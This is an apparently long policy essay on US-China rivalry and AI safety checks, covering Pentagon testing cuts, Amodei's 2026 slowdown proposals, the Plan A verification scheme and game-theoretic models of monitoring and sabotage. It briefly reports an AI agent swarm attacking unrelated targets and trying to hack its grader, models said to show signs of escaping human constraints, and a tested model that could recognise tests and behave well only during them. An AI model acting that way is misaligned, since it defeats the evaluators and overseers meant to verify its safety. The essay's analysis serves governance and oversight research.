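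The cuts to the testing office are the hardest change to attribute to an AI race. They came more than seven months before the strategy, affected testing of every kind of weapon and were part of a much wider reduction in staff. Hegseth said the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). He also cited the need to deploy weapons rapidly, so competition with other militaries may have played some part.

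Congress faces the same foreign rivals as the Pentagon but has been adding checks. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that policy on military AI has to account for what adversaries are doing, and senators from both parties have pushed for more safeguards. Rivalry therefore does not force a government to test less. It probably explains much of the strategy's emphasis on speed, and officials who dislike the checks for other reasons can use it as a strong argument for removing them.

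### China's own controls

The case for the United States racing to adopt military AI would look stronger if China's military had dropped its own checks. In his June order, Trump said that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He named no country and gave no example, and a government arguing for faster adoption has a motive to describe its rivals this way. His claim does not establish whether China has loosened its controls, kept them or never had strong ones. China's public statements in favour of human control would not settle the question either, because they do not show what its officers do.

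The same order tells American intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI, including the rules that govern it. Their findings could affect American testing. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state takes fewer precautions when it knows that its rival is careless. If American officials wrongly believe that China does not test its systems, they may test their own too little.

That model assumes that carelessness makes a competitor faster, but carelessness can also make a weapon perform worse on the battlefield. If China fielded barely tested AI, some of it would fail, and American commanders would have less reason to fear it.

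## The 2026 argument over slowing AI while China competes

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the whole AI industry to slow down in a proposal published on 12 September 2026, eight months after the Pentagon's strategy put speed ahead of testing. Anthropic and the Pentagon were then fighting in court. Over the next three months, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI, six American companies promised to hire outside auditors, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. Nearly everyone who argued about these steps mentioned competition with China, but they disagreed about its implications.

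### The September proposal

The debate began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Mok, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, 2026). Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for concern. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

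He did not ask anyone to stop. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm it. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
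3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

There was no joint pledge for companies to sign, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry should slow down, and he also promised to admit outside evaluators (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". More than 1,000 AI workers had also petitioned the US government (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). The immediate result was that two companies promised an extra check, but neither committed to slowing down.

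Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also noted that Amodei, despite his worries, had not delayed Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. The objection about penalties is a good one because an evaluator who finds a dangerous fault can report it but cannot make the company fix it. Anthropic partly conceded the point on the day of the essay, when its head of public policy called for a law that would require tests of leading models and let the government block unsafe ones.

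### How China limited the slowdown

Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. He agreed with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He expected the Chinese projects to take misalignment risks that American companies were working to prevent. If those projects avoided misalignment anyway, he thought, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

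The leader behaves this way in Armstrong and colleagues' model when enmity is at its maximum and the runner-up takes no precautions. Amodei's rule therefore makes sense if Chinese developers do no safety work that slows them down. If they do some, American companies could slow down by more than their lead without falling behind.

The rule also allows less time than Amodei wanted. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but in November he said American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The rest of the time would have to come from widening the lead or persuading China to slow down as well.

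Amodei proposed both slowing AI and preserving the US lead over China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he asked Washington to stop sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling. He had already made the case for a lead in early 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead on safety, while an even race would leave it with no good options. Export controls appealed to him because they could preserve a lead without requiring anyone to build faster.

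Amodei justified the September proposal by the behaviour of AI systems and the speed of progress. Rivalry did not prompt the proposal, but it did set the maximum length of the slowdown.

### Replies from Washington and Beijing

President Trump responded the next day by blaming "very negative forces" for raising scenarios that he said would not happen, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, he said that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. He proposed to "put guardrails" in place. House Speaker Mike Johnson also accepted the need for guardrails but said that Congress would not lead the effort to regulate AI safety. Johnson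 called losing the American edge a national security threat.

Trump wanted to preserve the lead, while Amodei thought it gave companies time, some of which they could use for safety. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders make the same argument as Trump when they ask the fictional President why they should stop while they are winning. Rivalry was Trump's stated reason for refusing a slowdown, but he did not reject every kind of check.

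In Beijing, the commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China but was also trying to slow it down and openly seeking a bigger American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so it would gain commercially from restrictions on them. Some Americans were also suspicious. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic.

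A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. Chen quotes Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, as saying that Washington feared China would catch up if America slowed down or tightened regulation, and that containing China was distracting from safety.

Xiang is right that a government trying to hold China back will find it harder to persuade China that a joint slowdown is about safety, even though the Global Times chose its experts and criticism of export controls serves China's interests. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, slowing a bitter rival can make that rival more reckless, which is another reason for caution.

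China objected to American motives, but its official publications treated the danger from AI as real. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called this the strongest language on such risks to have appeared in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

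The essay weakens the claim that China's leadership is indifferent to loss of control, but American officials cannot learn from it how thoroughly Chinese developers test their models. That month, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of a system. Those standards would be more useful evidence once published.

### Talks between the two governments

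Two days after Amodei's essay, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. After that meeting, later in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauded what he called an incident reporting hotline.

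Rivalry probably helped to prompt the channel. Two hostile states especially need one, because either might mistake an attack by runaway AI agents for an attack by the other's government. They could also use the channel to share what a check on an AI system had found, though the channel is not itself a check. In the RAND model, news of a danger makes restraint possible only if both countries hear and believe it.

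Each side also has reasons not to report accidents. A report can reveal how capable a system is, and in Ding's model of safety warnings, a rival may respond by speeding up. A rival may instead conclude that only the other side's systems are unsafe, which in Tan's model gives it more reason to deploy its own first.

The two countries had agreed on human control before. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Here too, rivalry favoured oversight, because each country would be a likely victim of a mistake by the other's machines. The promise was also easy to make, since neither country was known to want AI to make that decision. It required no tests and did not cover systems that warn of an attack or advise a president how to respond.

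Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they both saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

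If Bessent was right, the Shenzhen agreement covers far more decisions than the one from 2024. But it is also easier to satisfy on paper, because an officer who approves a list of targets without time to question it is still "involved". Neither country said how the other could confirm that it was keeping the promise.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, 16 days after dismissing the warnings, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with AI companies. His administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. According to Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors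 by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Rivalry therefore did not block these checks, even under a president who wanted above all to stay ahead of China. Alarm at home probably did more to prompt them, as Berkowitz describes a surge of anger in Congress and among the public. Rivalry may have shaped their form. A safety team and an auditor can work while development continues, so a government can ask for them without giving up any of its lead.

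The shared deadline also eases the pressure of domestic competition, because no company falls behind the other five by hiring an auditor. By early December, the auditors had not yet shown how much access they would get or what would happen if they found a serious fault.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei went further than the accord by revealing a delay in training, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that Anthropic had set itself a higher standard of alignment and security and needed time to meet it. No incident had caused the delay.

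Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead over the nearest American competitor, but only about 12% to 23% of a lead of six to 12 months over a Chinese one. By Amodei's figures, competition among American companies put more pressure on Anthropic than competition with China did.

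China may even have been part of the reason for the delay. One purpose was to better secure the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A rival that stole them could run the model without building it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought the danger of Chinese theft strengthened the case for better security. Another asked whether the delay was a real sacrifice, since the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to later stages of training anyway.

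In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is far below six weeks largely because Anthropic continued its research during the delay.

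Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. This sounds like a smaller step than the six-week delay, but it would have more effect if the company kept it up, because the wait would apply again and again as AI improved. The forecasters compared three measures:

| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
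|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the speed-up | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later |

For the six-week delay in pretraining, they gave only one estimate, of two to three days. All these figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Amodei suggested that the law should require the 60- to 90-day wait.

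Lifland treats a delay of two to three days as a weakness, which it is if the aim is to postpone dangerous AI. But a small delay is good if the aim is to improve alignment and security before training, because the company gained six weeks for that work while losing only days of progress. When checks delay progress so little, they are worthwhile even if they are unlikely to find a serious flaw. Three days is less than 2% of a six-month lead, so fear of China would be a weak argument against such a delay. Anthropic might lose more commercially from releasing a product later.

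### How people used estimates of China's lag

The people in this argument gave very different accounts of China's position, and often measured different things:

| Who and when | View of the gap | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, early 2025 | A two-year American lead, as a hypothetical | Spend perhaps six months of it on safety |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Democracies have a substantial lead in computing power | Avoid helping China catch up |
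| Trump, September 2026 | America is leading | Stay ahead |
| Amodei, November 2026 | American models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead | Slow down without stopping |
| AI Futures Project, December 2026 | The American lead is much shorter than the slowdown needed | Pause AI research and negotiate with China |

Trump saw a larger American lead over China than the AI Futures Project did, but he was less willing to pause, so a larger lead does not always make people more willing to do so. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and that America's lead is much shorter than that. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that America is serious about a deal. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing.

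Amodei's position depends more directly on the size of the lead. In his 2025 example, a country would use a quarter of its lead for safety. A quarter of a six- to 12-month lead is about six and a half to 13 weeks, so Anthropic's delay was close to the bottom of that range, though there is no sign that he calculated it this way. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's November argument as the claim that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that America has other ways to restrain China.

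The commenter who worried about theft also guessed that the lead had grown. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had made it much harder for Chinese companies to train models on the outputs of American ones, and so were now less afraid that China would catch up. This is plausible, but he offered no measurements, and Amodei did not say the lead had grown.

Even Amodei thought a lead over China justified only a slower pace. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A week later, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, he said he would support only a global pause that included China and that each side could verify. He also did not think the lead was secure. In January he described China as second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to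 overtake it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Stating the lead in months also hides what kind of lead it is. Bauschard points out that America could have the better model while China has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. A model cannot build drones without minerals, components, engineers and energy. The loss from delay depends on whether the rival would gain a specific ability that the other side could not counter, and a model's leaderboard rank does not show this.

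### Is there a race to win?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) question whether the lead in AI should matter this much. They argue that a race needs a finish line and that competition over AI has none, because whichever country is ahead, the other will keep working. In their view, the leader could make its victory permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival, or by threatening it with annihilation, and anyone who wants this should say so openly.

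They also argue that leads in AI do not last, because knowledge spreads to competitors. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Competitors can also train their models on a leader's outputs. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

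They accept that some technologies are harder to copy. America's lead in stealth aircraft lasted for decades, and a few companies' lead in the machines that make the most advanced chips has lasted as long, because both depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. Anthropic argued along similar lines for protecting the lead in May 2026, calling computing power the most important ingredient of leading models and saying that democracies mainly had to avoid squandering their advantage in it. The two arguments are compatible because software secrets may leak within months while a lead in chips lasts for years.

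Arbel and Tokson admit that self-improving AI is the strongest argument for a durable lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. That expectation has become less convincing since May, as AI has come to do more of the research. Faster progress also makes each month of lead more important. At the doubling rate that METR measured, a model six months ahead can handle software tasks about three times as long, and one 12 months ahead about ten times as long. Such a lead could matter in a conflict even if the rival matched it a year later.

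The leaks they describe also matter for Amodei's rule, because a country that relies on copying can catch up quickly but has less to copy once it draws level. So if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, China would not necessarily pull ahead as fast as it had caught up.

Arbel and Tokson argue that the idea of a race does harm whether or not the pressure is real. It can force developers to cut safety tests, or give those who already wanted to cut them "a convenient alibi". Belief in a race can also create one, because each country sees the other's spending as a threat and spends more itself. They call the lead worth having "on the margin", but want the government to weigh its benefits against the risks, as it does with drugs or cars. Amodei would agree that some of the lead is worth using for safety. Arbel and Tokson object to treating the lead as a limit that safety measures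 may never exceed.

The events of late 2026 fit the claim that competition both creates pressure and serves as an excuse. Trump cited China as his reason for not slowing down, then accepted auditors and safety teams that would cause little delay. One company paused pretraining for six weeks even though its closest competitors were only months behind. Neither decision proves that a longer delay would have been safe, but both indicate that officials and companies could do more checks than talk of a race implied.

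Bauschard also warns that a very large American lead could itself cause a conflict. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. According to the report, if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects before the advantage became permanent. Katzke and Futerman made a similar argument about superintelligence. Export controls that give America more time for tests could also give China a reason to act before those tests were finished, if it expected the American lead to be decisive.

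## AI 2040 and other plans for agreements that rivals can verify

Amodei said he would support a pause that China joins and both sides can verify. The most detailed plan for such a pause is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It recommends a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, and tells a story of what might follow. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project says it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. The group puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at only 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan.

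### From declared chips to a ceiling on capability

According to *Executive summary*, a reader's outline of the plan, the deal begins in 2029. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models while negotiators settle how training can resume. Companies can keep serving customers with their existing models.

The plan starts with chips because they are the easiest ingredient of AI to count. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes how American and Chinese auditors would track them. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so the auditors could make sure that every new chip went to a licensed buyer. They would look for existing chips in the giant data centres, which use as much electricity as whole power plants produce, and trace the rest through sales records.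 The AI Futures Project expects this search to find 98.5% of existing chips. Each country would then move its chips to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect.

From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models, up to a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. They must publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research clusters, though customers' conversations stay private. Each government regulates its own companies, and other governments can see how well it does so. In 2035 the two countries pause at AI that outperforms top human experts and use it to work on alignment. They move to more capable AI in 2040, but the plan lets them wait longer if alignment is still unsolved.

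Kokotajlo and his colleagues propose that the two sides destroy computing power if the deal collapses. Chips accumulate during a slowdown, so a race that restarted years later would go much faster than the one the deal had stopped. They therefore want every data centre built after the deal to be easy for the other side to destroy. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this. The rival could hold a kill switch, or each country could build its data centres where the rival could attack them without starting a world war, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

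Smaller violations are harder to handle. In the scenario, countries ban a training practice once most of them, weighted by bargaining power, agree that it is unsafe. A critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that this only gives well-informed governments a way to put pressure on one another. A reader replying to the AI Futures Project imagined a breach in which an Indian company publishes a new method in too little detail and its lenient regulator approves. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, so it reacts slowly. By then European and American companies have copied the method, and no government thinks the breach is worth a diplomatic fight. This invented example shows a real gap, because destroying data centres is far too heavy a penalty for a vague research paper.

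### How much a hidden project could do

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that if one country hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips and used them for a secret project, that project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a similar answer, using a model in which research speed rises with the square root of the computing power that a project spends on research. In this model, an unrestricted project whose computing power doubles every six months takes 18 months to get from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Suppose that project starts with all of a country's chips and spends half of them on research. A secret project that has 1.5% of those chips, uses them all for research and cannot get more would need about 15 years to make the same progress. With 5% of the chips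 it would need about eight years, and with 10% about six. So the plan can survive some cheating, but its safety margin depends heavily on the estimate of how many chips auditors would miss.

The hidden project would be faster than this if it copied what the declared companies published. It could also discover better methods itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that around half of the innovations in two well-known models took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the hidden project would need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked at scale.

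Some readers of *AI 2040* think that open research would lead someone to an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware, and that counting chips would then no longer help. The AI Futures Project replies that Plan A also slows algorithmic progress. One commenter says that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has accepted that regulators would have to do most of the work of slowing it, because openness alone does not remove the advantage of moving first.

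### What intelligence agencies would add

Inspectors can visit only the places they know about. Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, and eight of them concern secret projects. Intelligence agencies could intercept communications, follow payments for chips and staff, and recruit people close to the work. They could also read what researchers publish, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does to monitor nuclear programmes. Probably only tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI, few enough for an agency to notice when some of them disappear from public life. Watching for these disappearances will be less useful once AI systems do most of the research.

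Insiders may be the best source of information about violations. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers and their families asylum and money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow, from SALT I in 1972 to New START, explicitly allowed this kind of monitoring. Each side could use its own systems, such as satellites, and the other side could not interfere with them. An AI treaty could copy that rule for satellites, but no government is likely to promise to leave foreign spies alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets member countries demand an inspection of any site at short notice, and the inspected country cannot refuse. No country has ever used this right, perhaps because demanding such an inspection amounts to an accusation.

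Rivalry helps verification because a hostile government has its own reasons to search for a rival's secret laboratories and will pay for the search with or without a treaty. Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he envisions to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when Soviet agents were spying on the Manhattan Project.

Satellites are better at confirming that a data centre is off than at showing what a running one computes. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, judges that the technical tools for inspecting a running data centre are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, which would make the pause far more expensive than one that let data centres keep running under inspection.

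### Why growing computing power shortens an agreement

Gan asks how long a pause could last before one side would be better off cheating. In his main example, the follower is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

During the pause neither country's AI improves, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that began to cheat after a year would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that began after two years would need only 5.7. The leader's visible advantage would be unchanged, but the leader would have less than half as long as at the start to discover the cheating and respond.

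Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it gets away with it, but 1 if its rival discovers the cheating in time and restarts its own programme. If the chance of timely discovery is *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*, which is no better than keeping the pause once *p* reaches about 32%.

To give that chance within *w* months, monitoring must produce discoveries at a rate of at least 0.383/*w* a month. Monitoring at a rate of *m* costs each country 27*m*, and the pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two conditions can both hold only while *w* is at least 6.9 months:

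| Month of the pause | Time to catch up (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff after monitoring (a race pays 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to month 31.8, and doubling the cost makes the agreement not worthwhile from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart after a discovery, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

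A 32% chance of discovery, which seems achievable for a good intelligence service, is only enough to make cheating unprofitable. A follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause, the two countries would need about six times as much monitoring, which would cost each of them 5.2, far more than the pause is worth to them.

Plan A's pause lasts five years, so on these numbers it would fail in its second year, but the kill switches and foreign data centres could prevent that. If a country can destroy every data centre its rival has built since the pause began, the rival has only its old chips to cheat with, and the time to catch up does not shrink.

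Open research has the opposite effect, because Plan A deliberately lets other countries reach the same level. In Gan's model, an agreement between two equal countries lasts about 12 months if a country that cheats would need a year of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead. If six months would be enough, the agreement cannot start. A plan that removes the leader's advantage therefore needs cheaper monitoring than one that preserves it.

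Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project, so his results are not independent support for its forecasts. They also imply that greater danger can make cheating harder to deter. With the 80% risk of catastrophe that his model gives for a full-speed race, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than start racing. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

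### Confirming limits and confirming checks

The methods so far check whether a rival is secretly building something it promised not to build. A government may also want to know whether its rival properly tests the systems it is allowed to have. In Gan's model, this helps the agreement last. If the follower matches the leader's safety research and both can verify it, the pause is worth more and lasts until month 25.5.

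A large training run occupies thousands of chips and leaves many records. If 300 of a data centre's records come from forbidden training and auditors examine a random 1% of all its records, they have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of the 300. But a skipped safety test leaves no records, and a useless test can leave much the same records as a good one.

Auditors may be able to examine records without learning a company's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes attaching devices to every wire between a data centre and the outside world. The devices compute a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data but changes if anyone alters them. The auditor keeps the fingerprints while the data stay with their owner.

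In the next step described in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the auditor picks some records at random, and the owner has to load them into a secure facility that reports its findings only in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. If the owner loads false records, the fingerprints do not match. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure the equipment was wired correctly, according to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*.

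The same kind of facility could support a cross-check between rivals. China could load a model, the United States could load its own tests, and the facility would report only which tests the model passed. A thousand pass-or-fail answers contain at most 1,000 bits, while a model with a trillion parameters of one byte each takes up eight trillion bits. Unlike the Chinese model in *AI 2027*, the model would have no control over the computers that tested it, but it could still recognise the tests and behave well until they were over. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the tested model was the one China used every day.

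Plan A goes further by having AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything that the AIs in the licensed data centres do and report anything suspicious to people, according to Astral Codex Ten. An American monitor would be more independent of a Chinese system than another model from the same company would be. But all these developers would learn from the same published research, so their models might miss the same problems. China would also worry that the monitor could be used for spying, and would want strict limits on what it could send out of the data centre.

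Companies could take a simpler step before any treaty. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that they regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The proposals differ in how much they show about a rival's checks:

| Proposal | What it could confirm | What it could miss |
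|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and inspecting data centres | Declared chips are not training a forbidden model | Hidden chips, and whether anyone tests the permitted models |
| Lifland's audited reports | How much computing power goes to safety research | Whether that research is any good |
| Permanent auditors inside companies, from Scher's list | Staff are not doing forbidden research and, with a wider mandate, are running tests | A system that behaves well only during tests |
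| Open research under Plan A | How companies train and test their models | Details that a company leaves out |
| A rival's tests in a secure facility | A model passes tests that its owner did not choose | A system that recognises the tests |
| Monitoring by foreign AI systems | How a system behaves in daily use | Faults that the monitor shares or cannot recognise |

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that openness would let people learn which practices are frightening and stop using them. Openness is more useful than a fixed limit when nobody yet knows which practices are dangerous.

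Military systems are the hardest to verify. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons. Foreign inspectors are therefore least likely to see what checks a state places on its drones and targeting systems, which its rivals have most reason to fear.

### Using up a lead or shutting down

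The AI Futures Project also describes four alternatives to Plan A. *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* summarises them as sabotage (Plan B), a shorter slowdown (Plan C), a race (Plan D) and a shutdown (Plan S).

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) defends a version of Plan C as a fallback if no global pause is possible. The leading companies that care about alignment would pause together for as long as their lead over the next developer lasted. They would use that time for alignment research, with help from AI just short of superintelligence, and release their own superintelligence just before their rivals caught up. The plan requires no treaty with China, but the companies would need good intelligence about China to estimate their lead. They would lose the race if they overestimated it and give up months of safety work if they underestimated it.

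Gan's simulations allow a rough comparison between pausing alone and pausing together. When both countries race at full speed, the risk of catastrophe is 80%. If only the leader pauses, it can wait at most 12 months without losing its lead, which lowers the risk to 29%. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers it to 27%, but they can pause for longer, and a 24-month joint pause lowers it to 7%. On these figures, the main benefit of an agreement is that it allows a longer pause than the leader could safely take alone. This result depends on the assumption that the first country to finish its system makes the world safe from the other's AI. If the follower goes on to finish its own system, the risk is 79% even after a 24-month joint pause.

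How a leader slows down also affects the risk. One rule in Gan's model makes researchers use an AI model from some months earlier, which resembles the waiting period that Amodei proposed. The rule makes the leader's own AI safer. But if the follower keeps racing, it raises the global risk from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most at the end, when the follower can catch up with a less safe system.

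Plan S would stop AI development. This would make a treaty simpler to verify, because inspectors would only have to look for new models, not judge how well developers had tested them. The AI Futures Project worries most that a shutdown would eventually break down and the race would resume. A reader suggested also destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that a new race could not start for 10 to 20 years. The group answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would matter much more if nobody else had any.

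### Sabotage in place of an agreement

Plan B requires intelligence on rivals but no agreement with them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They might start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. A government that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing.

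The threat works only if intelligence agencies can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Suppose a rival comes close to superintelligence in one year out of 20. An agency raises the alarm in 90% of those years, but also in 10% of the other years. About two-thirds of its alarms would then be false. Supporters can reply that a state would begin with a cyberattack, and that delaying a harmless project for a few weeks does little harm. The victim may consider the attack more serious, especially if it cannot tell whether a foreign government or a runaway AI was responsible.

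A state might also hide its project or bury it too deep to attack. The largest data centres are hard to conceal, and Kokotajlo thinks that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. But finding a data centre is easier than assessing the AI inside it, and American analysts were wrong for years even about Soviet missiles.

The threat of sabotage can also discourage testing. Suppose a project needs eight months of development and four months of tests, and each month there is a 10% chance that a rival stops it. The project has a 28% chance of finishing with the tests and a 43% chance without them. A rival could remove the incentive to skip tests by promising to spare projects that tested their systems properly. But it would need to see the tests to keep that promise, and a government that expects sabotage will be reluctant to let foreigners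 in.

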